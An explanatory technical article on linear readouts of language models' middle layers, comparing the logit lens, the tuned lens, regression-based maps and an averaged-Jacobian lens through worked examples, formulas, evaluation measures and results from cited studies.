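# Do linear readouts of a language model's middle layers match what the model finally says?

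## What does it mean to read a middle layer as words?

A linear readout of a language model translates the model's internal state, partway through its computation, into a ranked list of words. Interpretability researchers, who study what neural networks compute internally, use these lists to examine a model's intermediate results before it produces any text. The method takes little compute, since one or two matrix multiplications turn a few thousand unlabelled numbers into words such as "spider" or "Mars". Whether those words match the model's final output depends as much on what counts as a match as on the matrix used.

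### From tokens to a prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and splits "autoregressive" into "aut" and "oregressive". Given any text, the model outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token from that distribution, appends it and runs the model again.

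Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which has 1,600 entries in the largest GPT-2 and usually several thousand in newer models. The vector begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds something to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions; another, the multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. Write $h_\ell$ for the state after layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ for what layer $\ell$ adds:

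$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + u_\ell$$

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, unroll this recursion: the state at any layer equals the initial encoding plus everything that the layers up to that point have written. The same bookkeeping works from the middle onward. In a model with $L$ layers,

$$h_L = h_\ell + u_{\ell+1} + \dots + u_L$$

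so a middle state is literally one term of the final state.

To get from $h_L$ to a prediction, the model first applies a final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding $W_U$, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The inner product of a token's row with the normalised state is that token's score, or logit. Finally, the softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax preserves the order of the tokens, so the logits are enough to rank them.

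### The logit lens

Every $h_\ell$ has the same width as $h_L$, so nothing prevents anyone from applying these last steps early. Doing so gives the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes the result as the token the model would output if the later layers added nothing. In the sum above, the lens keeps $h_\ell$ and drops the other terms, so all of its error about the next token comes from those dropped terms.

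The method dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT*. In the 48-layer version of the model, the top token typically began as nonsense, became a guess of roughly the right kind (the right part of speech, for example), and then settled on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. After "aut", in a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, an early guess was "oreceptor", which later gave way to the correct "oregressive". In another test, the text used the word "plasma" in one sentence and then repeated the sentence almost verbatim, so that "plasma" was clearly the next token. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but the word reached the top of the readout only in the very last layers. The model must have carried enough information to copy the word all along, in a form that led the lens to rank the word low.

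The logit lens is not guaranteed to work on a middle layer. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could perform exactly the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would lose no information but turn the readout into gibberish. Two tendencies in transformers make this less likely. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the input alone is easy to learn, and the coordinates tend to persist from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. These tendencies make the logit lens plausible near the output, where few updates remain, but give much less reason to trust it a third of the way up.

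Later work bears this out, though researchers disagree on where "near the output" begins. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) says the residual stream arrives in token coordinates "very late". *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricted its logit-lens analysis to the last ten layers, on the grounds that the unembedding is never trained to read earlier ones. The lens works poorly overall on some models. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, could not get plausible predictions from BLOOM or GPT-Neo this way, so they trained a correction for each layer.

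*J-Space* illustrates the typical pattern with a small run on Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". Of the layers shown, 15 to 30, the readouts at the lower layers were bland continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. This is only one prompt on one model, but "spider" is an odd result for a method that supposedly reads off an early prediction, because nobody would continue the sentence with "has spider".

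Papers use the name "logit lens" for slightly different computations, which matters when comparing them. nostalgebraist's plots used normalised states without the learned gain, while Barez and colleagues write the lens as $W_U h_\ell$, with no normalisation. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), which studies transformers that run the same layers repeatedly, applies the normalisation and the output matrix as the model does at its output, and the formula above follows that convention. Dividing a state by a positive number cannot reorder the list, but applying the gain can. Training fits the gain to final states only. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) still uses the final normalisation on middle states and calls the mismatch a known defect.

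### A two-dimensional example

Take a model with a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of two words. The unembedding row for "cat" is $(1,0)$ and the row for "dog" is $(0,1)$, so the first coordinate is the score for "cat" and the second the score for "dog". Leave out the normalisation, which would not change the order here. Suppose that the layers after the middle one, taken together, multiply the state by

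$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a quarter turn clockwise. On some prompt the middle state is $(0,1)$. The later layers turn it into $(1,0)$, and the model answers "cat" with probability 0.73. The logit lens, applied to $(0,1)$ directly, reads "dog" with probability 0.73. The readout is confident and wrong, and nothing about the list itself would warn anyone.

The logit lens is sometimes right. If the middle state is $(1,0)$, the later layers produce $(0,-1)$. "Cat" then scores 0 and "dog" scores −1, so the model outputs "cat", and the logit lens on $(1,0)$ also gives "cat". Over all directions in the plane, the lens agrees with the output exactly half the time, which is chance for two words. Someone who tested it on a single prompt where the two agree could easily conclude that it works.

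Applying $M$ before unembedding fixes this problem. A matrix that converts a middle state into the final layer's coordinates is called a transport map, and the logit lens is the special case where that map is the identity. With the right map, the direction $(0,1)$ at the middle layer is read as "cat", even though the same direction means "dog" at the final layer.

Later layers can produce such a turn even though they only add to the residual stream. To move $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, they have to add $(1,-1)$, which is about 1.4 times as long as the state itself. If they added only a tenth of that, the final state would be $(0.1, 0.9)$, and the lens readout and the model's output would both be "dog". So the logit lens is roughly reliable when the remaining updates are small compared with the gaps between the leading scores.

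The example is also ambiguous if we see only that the middle readout was "dog" and the output was "cat". The later layers may turn every state by the same quarter circle, in which case the middle state already meant "cat" and the readout was wrong. Or they may have added $(1,-1)$ on this prompt alone, because attention brought in a new fact, in which case "dog" was a fair reading and the later layers changed it. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining these tools to non-experts, warns that later layers can overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, which is the second case. We can't distinguish the two cases from a single prompt, but we can from many, because a change of coordinates is the same on every prompt and a revision is not. This is why researchers estimate one fixed map per layer from a large body of text, either by training it against the model's final output or by averaging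 the derivative of the later layers.

### Three things a readout might track

Even with a perfect transport map, "does the readout match what the model says?" has no answer until somebody names the target.

The obvious way to judge a readout is to compare it with the next token, meaning the model's own top prediction at that position (which may differ from the word that actually follows in a given text). It can also be compared with the words the model produces later. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening line of a couplet, "The soldier marched into the night," and looked at the start of the second line. Their readout, which uses an averaged derivative as its transport map, contained "fight". The model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The readout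 did not match the next token, which begins "Prepared", but it did match the last word of the line, five words later.

The remaining target is an intermediate concept, which the model must work out in order to answer but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In one prompt from Gurnee and colleagues, the model has to identify a planet and give its colour. The intermediate concept is Mars and the answer is "red". Suppose two readouts of the same middle layer have different top words, one "Mars" and the other "red". The "red" readout succeeds if the target is the next token, while the "Mars" readout succeeds if the target is the intermediate concept. If the target is later text, "Mars" counts as a hit only if the model names the planet at some point after "red", which can be checked only by letting it generate more.

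On this prompt, the logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, whereas a map trained to match the final output showed "red" from about 38% of the way up through the layers. The trained map predicts the answer better, but for that reason it is a poor guide to how the model reached it.

The "spider" in the Gemma run is a mistake as a next token but is just what one would hope to find as an intermediate concept. Some readout words don't clearly fit any of the three targets. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the output and it is not obvious that the model needed them to count.

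A hit on any of these targets also does not show that the model uses the information. If "Mars" is at the top of the list, the state points in a direction that the map associates with "Mars", but later layers may not use that direction to arrive at "red". *Beyond the Training Horizon* makes this distinction explicitly for the logit lens and pairs its readouts with interventions, in which the experimenter alters the state and watches whether the output changes. *PatchLens* notes that a model may rely on information that never reaches the top of the list, so a miss does not show that the information is unused.

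### Measures

Four measures do most of the work in the experiments that compare readouts.

- The top-k hit rate is the share of cases in which the target token is among the first k entries of the readout. Gurnee and colleagues use a lenient version, pass@k, which counts an intermediate as found if it makes the top k at any layer, so a word that flickers up once scores the same as one that stays for half the network.
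- Rank is the target's place in the list, with 1 the best. It separates near misses from real ones: in GPT-2's vocabulary, rank 12 and rank 40,000 are both failures at k = 10.
- KL divergence compares two whole distributions, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, where $p$ is usually the model's final output and $q$ the readout. It is zero when they are identical; in the cat-and-dog example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.46.
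- Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from −1 to 1 and ignores size, which makes it useful for asking whether two transport maps assign the same direction to the same token.

KL divergence needs a full distribution to compare against, which the model provides for the next token. For an intermediate concept, the experimenter usually has only a word chosen in advance, such as "Mars", and must use rank or hit rate instead. Low KL divergence therefore shows that a lens agrees with the model's next-token distribution, but not whether it recovers intermediate concepts. Of the three lenses that Gurnee and colleagues compared, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the output recovered the fewest intermediates.

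## How is a readout fitted to the model's final output?

The tuned lens had the lowest KL divergence in that comparison because it is trained to minimise that measure. Belrose and colleagues built it in 2023 by running text through a trained model, recording the state at every layer and the model's final prediction, and fitting one map per layer from the state to the prediction. They kept the model's weights frozen.

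### What went wrong with the logit lens

The logit lens failed visibly on some models. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top word was often the token that the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had adapted the method by running the model's last layer on the middle state before unembedding. Even so, the readouts of the 2.7-billion-parameter version made no sense before layer 21 on the sample passage that Belrose and colleagues plotted.

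Bias is harder to spot, because it doesn't show up in any single readout. To measure it, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text, did the same for the model's final output, and took the KL divergence between the two averages. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means that the lens's average probabilities are lower than the model's by a factor of about sixteen, taking a geometric average weighted by the model's probabilities. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

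The bias of the logit lens matters to anyone who treats the readouts at successive layers as a guess that the model keeps revising. A rational forecaster's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict. Someone who knew the lens's bias could predict at every layer how the readout would move on average, so at least part of the movement from layer to layer is an artefact of the lens.

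### The tuned lens

The correction has two parts, one for each thing that the logit lens gets wrong. If the later layers add roughly the same vector on every prompt, that vector is a much better stand-in for their work than the zero that the logit lens assumes, so the tuned lens adds a constant $b_\ell$. The coordinates also drift from layer to layer. In Pythia 12B, for example, layer 4 introduces two directions with such high variance that they dominate comparisons between layers, and even without them the states at distant layers vary along increasingly different directions. A matrix $A_\ell$ takes care of this:

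$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training chooses $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the readout:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\right]$$

The readout is trained to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes, rather than to predict the word that actually follows in the text. A readout trained on the true next word could learn facts about language that the model had not learned, and it would then be a second language model attached to the first.

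Training starts with $A_\ell$ equal to the identity and $b_\ell$ equal to zero, so the tuned lens is initially identical to the logit lens. In the cat-and-dog example, training would turn the identity into the quarter turn $M$, which brings the divergence to zero. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total, and could fit every layer of a model in under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. They kept the model's own unembedding, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. For the largest GPT-2, $A_\ell$ has 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 80 million.

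On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave more probability than the logit lens to the words that came next, and it removed most of the bias. A map trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers. A set of maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, with a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a set trained on Vicuna itself. We would expect this if the maps mostly describe a change of coordinates that neighbouring layers share and fine-tuning barely alters.

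### Regression on the final state

In the same month, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, proposed a cheaper map. They left the unembedding out of the fit and asked only for the matrix that brings middle states as close as possible to the final states of the same tokens:

$$\min_{A}\ \sum_s \left\| A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_L^{(s)} \right\|^2$$

This is ordinary linear regression. It needs no long training run, and they fitted it on a single random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. On the 48-layer GPT-2, the regression map's top word matched the model's own more often than the logit lens did at every layer, by over 20 percentage points at each layer up to the 44th. In early layers the match rate was 28% to 45%. (Their Precision@k for larger k counts how often the top word of the readout is among the model's k likeliest words, the reverse of the top-k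 hit rate defined earlier.)

Readouts fitted with the two losses can rank different words first. Suppose that two prompts produce the same middle state because attention has not yet brought in the information that distinguishes them, and that the later layers turn this state into $(5,0)$ on the first prompt and $(0,5)$ on the second. Suppose also that the vocabulary gains a third word, "pet", so that the unembedding rows are $(1,0)$ for "cat", $(0,1)$ for "dog" and $(0.8,0.8)$ for "pet", and that normalisation is again left out. The model then answers "cat" on the first prompt and "dog" on the second, each with probability 0.73, while "pet" gets 0.27 on both.

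Any fitted map has to give the same result for both prompts. Regression gives the midpoint of the two final states, $(2.5, 2.5)$, where "pet" scores highest with probability 0.69, although the model never ranks it first. Minimising KL divergence gives the average of the two output distributions, which is 0.37 each for "cat" and "dog" and 0.27 for "pet". The vector that produces this average is about $(-0.52, -0.52)$, far from either final state. So a tuned lens can match the average output distribution exactly while producing a final state that the model never produces.

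Later work kept the squared error but used a smaller map. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) passes the state through a bottleneck with 1% of its width, or 16 numbers for the largest GPT-2. A full matrix fits each coordinate of the final state independently, so a few coordinates with huge variance don't worsen the fit of the others. When all the coordinates must be predicted from the same 16 numbers, minimising squared error prioritises the ones that vary most, whether or not they matter for the next word. Regression is also related to the averaged derivative behind the Jacobian lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a 1981 result of Stein's to interpret that derivative as another linear fit to the later layers.

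### Two uses from 2026

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, trained a small transformer (12 layers, 125 million parameters) whose internal units are built to be easy to interpret. Reading its middle layers with the logit lens gave a decoding accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08. Learning a linear map for each layer raised this to between 0.30 and 0.36. These results come from one training run of an unusual architecture, but the size of the gain fits the older results.

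Oskin also traces a single prompt, "It was the best of times, it was the", which the model completes with "worst". With the logit lens, words related to "best" and "worst" appear only in layers 9 to 11. With the tuned lens, "worst" appears in what layer 3 adds to the residual stream, and "opposite" in what layer 5 adds, so the answer seems to become visible six layers earlier. Part of that gain may come from the choice of position rather than from the map. Oskin took every logit-lens readout from the last position of the prompt, but for the tuned lens picked, for each addition, the position where the readout was most relevant to the task. Choosing the best of several positions would make the logit lens look better too. Also, "worst" is the last of the five words shown for layer 3, after "confusion", "highlight", "main" and "frustration".

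Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, used tuned lenses to compare ordinary transformers with ones that copy or repeat their layers, at sizes from 360 million to 3 billion parameters. They stopped each model after a given number of layers, decoded the state there, and generated answers of up to five tokens on nineteen tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. To check the pipeline for errors, they confirmed that the results matched the logit lens when an identity map replaced the trained one, and matched the unmodified model when they decoded after the last layer. Neither check shows whether a trained map at an earlier layer reads an answer already present in the state or predicts it. Kapl and colleagues claim only that their readouts measure how accessible a prediction is, not which layers compute it.

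### A forecast from whatever correlates

That caveat applies to every map trained this way, and it follows from the loss. Take all the occasions on which some middle state $h$ occurs. The KL loss equals a constant minus the average of $\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p$ is the model's final distribution and $q$ the readout, and this is smallest when $q$ is the average of those final distributions:

$$q^*(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,p_{\text{final}} \mid h_\ell = h\,\right]$$

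Training moves the tuned lens towards the best prediction of the model's final output from the middle layer's state, though an affine map can only approximate it. Anything in the state that correlates with the output will improve the prediction, even if the layer does not already hold the answer.

This can mislead, as on the planet prompt from the previous section, where the tuned lens showed "red" from early in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens picks up what kind of word the answer will be and then shows the likeliest word of that kind. An early layer could easily contain the information that the question is about a colour, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour. A similar prompt about Neptune would help to test this. In the early layers, the lens would probably still show "red" if it had picked up only the kind of word, but it would show "blue" if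 it had picked up the answer. Barez and colleagues make the same objection more generally, arguing that the learned map may hide intermediate steps behind something that resembles the final output.

The early-layer figures for regression need the same caution, because the current token is often enough to predict the next one. For example, "States" is likely to follow "United". The residual stream encodes the current token from the start, so a linear map can learn many such pairs without help from any layer. Yom Din and colleagues took their figures of 28% to 45% as a sign that GPT-2 often predicts its final output in early layers, but showing that the layers contribute would require a comparison with a map fitted to the initial encoding, before the first layer has run. A modest part of what the maps for the 24-layer GPT-2 learned was also specific to the corpus. When Yom Din and colleagues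 swapped these maps between Wikipedia and news articles, the match rate fell by 5.5% in one direction and 8% in the other, averaged over layers.

None of this matters when the aim is to save computation by stopping early, because a good guess at the final output is then as useful as the output itself. With a target of 95% agreement with the full 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues skipped 3.3 layers on average using regression maps, compared with 1.4 using the logit lens.

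### The bias term in early layers

A fitted readout can predict the output better while revealing little about the prompt. The clearest example is from July 2026, when Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens and the logit lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the network, the two lenses assigned similar directions to the same token (cosine similarity of about 0.9), yet their readouts were very different. When they removed the learned constant $b_\ell$ from the tuned lens, the difference almost vanished. The matrix $A_\ell$ was in effect still the identity, and the tuned lens's whole advantage in predicting the output came from the constant, which is the same for every prompt.

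They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. The readout does still contain $h_\ell$, as the logit lens does, but the tuned lens adds only a fixed vector at each layer, which can't carry information about the input. Lower KL divergence in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5 is therefore no evidence that those layers have begun to predict anything. Training may partly explain why the tuned lens adds so little. Its matrix starts at the identity, and the version that Kapl and colleagues use also has a standard penalty on large weights that pulls the matrix back there, so it will stay close unless moving away lowers the training loss enough to outweigh the penalty.

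A readout can score well even if its output doesn't depend on the model's state. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on four prompts in five and 0.1 on the fifth. A readout that always gave "cat" a probability of 0.74 would agree with the model's top word 80% of the time. It would also have no bias on the measure described above, because its average equals the model's average. Removing the logit lens's bias was an improvement, but a lens can be unbiased without using any information from the state.

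This can also happen without $b_\ell$, which the regression maps leave out. Some directions in the residual stream have nearly the same large value on every prompt, and a matrix can use one of them as a constant term.

### Does the model use what the lens uses?

Belrose and colleagues intervened on the model to test whether the tuned lens relies on features that merely correlate with the model's output. At a given layer, they searched for the direction whose removal changes the lens's readout most, then repeated the search, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones. They removed a direction by setting the state's component along it to its average over the dataset. They then removed each direction from the model's state at that layer, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between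 a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model was 0.89, and they found no direction that was important to the lens but not to the model.

A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text, then compared how the lens's and the model's predictions changed. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

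There is also evidence that a tuned lens can do more than approximate the final output. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong answers. Accuracy read through the tuned lens peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one, so the early readouts were right more often than the models' final answers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models, including Qwen 3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompts are sequences from a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known, and readouts from early-to-middle layers came closer to those probabilities than the models' own outputs did. The paper's explanation is that the models form a nearly optimal prediction early and later layers make it slightly worse. That may be right, but the lens would have some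 advantage anyway, because it approximates an average of final distributions, and averaging noisy predictions of the same thing tends to reduce the error.

The removal test is strong evidence against one version of the objection, that the lens relies on a feature the model never uses. It is much weaker against the "red" example. Both the model and the lens use the information that the question is about a colour, so removing it would change both outputs. The lens would therefore pass the test even if the model had not yet identified the planet by that layer.

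## How does an averaged Jacobian stand in for the remaining layers?

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. They get its transport map by calculating how the final state would respond to a tiny change in the middle state and averaging that response over many texts. The map isn't fitted to the model's output and, unlike the tuned lens, gives no weight to a feature that merely correlates with that output.

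### The derivative of the later layers

A derivative is the rate at which a function's output changes with its input. When both are vectors, every pair of an output coordinate and an input coordinate has its own rate, and the table of all these rates is the Jacobian. Here the input is the middle state $h_{\ell,t}$ at token position $t$, and the output is the final state at position $t'$. Because of attention the positions can differ, but $t'$ can't come before $t$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the middle state changes the final state by approximately

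$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

In the cat-and-dog example, the later layers always multiply the state by $M$, so their Jacobian is $M$ on every prompt. A single prompt would be enough to find the right map. Real layers are nonlinear, so their Jacobian changes from one position to the next.

When $t' = t$, the Jacobian has a familiar part. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so

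$$\frac{\partial h_{L,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} = I + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \frac{\partial u_{k,t}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Using only the identity $I$ gives the logit lens. The Jacobian for later positions has no identity term, because a middle state can affect them only through attention.

Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts, source positions and target positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

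The readout then applies the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Averaging is meant to isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, which a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes with how that prompt uses the concept. Because the targets include later positions, the top words are those that the state tends to make the model say now or later. The map has no constant like the tuned lens's $b_\ell$, because the derivative of a constant is zero.

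Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction at layer $\ell$ that corresponds to one vocabulary token. Apart from the final normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the layer-$\ell$ state.

### Computing it row by row

Backpropagation, the algorithm that also trains neural networks, finds the derivatives of a single number with respect to everything that influenced it, in one pass from the output back towards the input. The final state has $d$ coordinates, so a full Jacobian takes $d$ backward passes. For each prompt, the procedure is:

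1. Run the model forward and store the states at every layer and position.
2. Pick coordinate $i$ of the final state, add up its values at all positions, and propagate the derivative of that sum backwards. The result at source position $t$ is the summed effect on all target positions. Positions before $t$ contribute zero, which restricts the sum to $t' \ge t$ automatically.
3. Average the result over source positions. This gives row $i$ of the prompt's matrix, for every layer at once.
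4. Repeat for the remaining coordinates.

A last step averages the matrices over prompts.

The procedure sums over targets, while the formula averages over them. For example, a three-token prompt has six source-target pairs, but the procedure divides their total by three instead of six. If every pair counts equally and all prompts have the same length, the two differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the final normalisation removes. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, point out that Anthropic's reference code also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, which have unusual statistics and act as attention sinks (positions that attract attention whatever they contain).

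### What it costs

In a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer timed the procedure on the 24-layer GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters and 1,024 coordinates. On one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre GPU, 100 prompts took 40 minutes, so the 1,000 prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used would take about 6.7 hours. The running time depends on the earliest layer of interest, because a backward pass that reaches layer 4 has already gone through all the layers above it. Early layers also need more prompts. The error fell with the square root of the number of prompts at every depth, but it was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so matching layer 20's accuracy at layer 4 would take roughly 16 times as many prompts.

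Once $J_\ell$ has been computed, reading a state takes one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens. This adds only about 2% to the lens's computation on this model because the unembedding accounts for most of it. Someone who wants to watch for particular words can use much less computation by calculating the J-lens vectors for those words in advance. By the engineer's figures, a full-vocabulary readout of one layer adds 17% to the model's own computation per token, while reading 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2%.

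Using random vectors reduces the computation needed to estimate the Jacobian. Each backward pass starts from a random vector $v$ whose entries are +1 or −1, rather than isolating one coordinate, and returns the corresponding mixture of rows, $v^\top J$. Multiplying this mixture by $v$ gives an estimate of the whole matrix. With two rows $r_1$ and $r_2$, the vector $(1,1)$ gives $r_1 + r_2$ as the estimate of each, and $(1,-1)$ gives $r_1 - r_2$ and $r_2 - r_1$. Averaging over the two vectors gives $r_1$ and $r_2$. *jspace-lenses*, a set of lenses from an open replication, uses this kind of estimator with 32 random vectors per prompt and 1,000 prompts for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 3,584 coordinates, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096.

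Using random vectors reduces computation less than it seems to, because each estimate is very noisy. Even if every prompt had the same Jacobian, the typical error after $n$ random vectors would be $\sqrt{(d-1)/n}$ times the size of the matrix. For Qwen, the error would be more than ten times the size of the matrix after one prompt, and still about a third of its size after 1,000 prompts with fresh vectors each time. Those 1,000 prompts take 32,000 backward passes, while the exact method takes 35,840 for ten prompts. If ten prompts are enough, the exact method may well give a better estimate for a similar amount of computation.

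### Which choices matter

Ten prompts seem to be enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, at least on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues built Jacobian lenses from between 1 and 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each. They tested how well each lens recovered intermediate concepts, and how much the model's output changed when they removed a concept's lens vector from the state. From about 10 sequences upwards, the Jacobian lens did better than the other two on both tests, and more data brought only modest gains. All 1,000 sequences total 128,000 tokens, about one five-hundredth of what Belrose and colleagues used to train a tuned lens.

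Gurnee and colleagues also tried using narrower corpora, dropping the first few tokens of each sequence, and dropping positions where the next token was not a letter or digit. None of these changes meaningfully improved on ordinary pretraining-like text.

Their default lens for Sonnet 4.5 uses the penultimate layer's state as its target, one layer earlier than in the formula. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy words to the readouts. They suggest this is because that layer specialises in calibrating the next-token probabilities. In another variant, they froze the attention patterns, so that a change in the middle state could affect what information later positions receive but not where they attend. This sometimes gave vectors with a larger effect on the output. They also compared means with medians, because a few prompts or positions can have extremely large Jacobians. The recipes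 performed similarly, though the mean and the penultimate layer were slightly better for recovering intermediates.

The choice of position pairs seems to matter more. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, by Yan, Ding and colleagues at Alibaba, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of source and target positions, and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these large entries link a position to itself or to its neighbours. Others involve a few special positions that influence much of the later text, or that receive influence from much of the earlier text. They then built lenses for Qwen3-8B from selected pairs only, using the same 200 examples each time:

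| Pairs included | Final layers in a row matching the next token | Layer-position cells showing an intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 0.98 | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 1.00 | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 1.00 | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 0.98 | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.1 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.0 |

The last column counts the combinations of layer and position where an intermediate concept ranks in the top ten, averaged over six kinds of task. Keeping the largest 10% or 20% of pairs raises the count by nearly a fifth. The count also rises when a concept that every lens finds stays in the top ten for more layers, so the filtered lens may not be finding more concepts.

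Removing the same-position pairs hurts next-token prediction, as expected when the identity term is lost, but it also lowers the count of intermediate concepts. The pattern depends on the task. On multi-step reasoning prompts, using only later positions gave a score of 16.8, about the same as using all pairs, while using only the same position gave 13.3. Yan and colleagues had hoped that the two kinds of pair would separate next-word prediction from intermediate concepts, but they report that the two are more closely linked than their pictures of the Jacobian suggested.

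Small models may need another adjustment. On the 24-layer GPT-2, the engineer's Jacobian lens agreed with the next-token prediction less than the logit lens did, because its strongest directions favoured grammar and punctuation. Replacing $J_\ell$ with $J_\ell + \lambda I$ improved agreement at every layer as $\lambda$ grew. A very large $\lambda$ turns the lens into the logit lens, so some improvement was guaranteed wherever the logit lens had been ahead. But at layer 12 the adjusted lens scored 0.294, above the logit lens's 0.275. That comparison comes from one model and one metric, and some of the post's samples were as small as 32.

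### When the average slope is a regression slope

The regression map of Yom Din and colleagues fits one line across many middle states, whereas the averaged Jacobian measures the slope at each state separately. For Gaussian states, which follow a bell curve, the two approaches give the same answer. In one dimension, let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute and let $h$ be Gaussian with mean $\mu$, variance $\sigma^2$ and density $p$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ to $p$:

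$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh$$

(provided that $f(h)\,p(h)$ vanishes at infinity). For a bell curve, $p'(h) = -\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(h)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\text{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\text{Var}(h)}$$

which is the least-squares slope. This is Stein's lemma. Yan and colleagues apply the version for vectors,

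$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

and interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear prediction of the average final state at present and future positions.

The lemma also helps explain why so few prompts are needed. In a regression, each state gives one input-output pair, so fitting a $d \times d$ matrix takes at least $d$ states, and in practice many more, whereas the Jacobian at each position is already a full $d \times d$ matrix.

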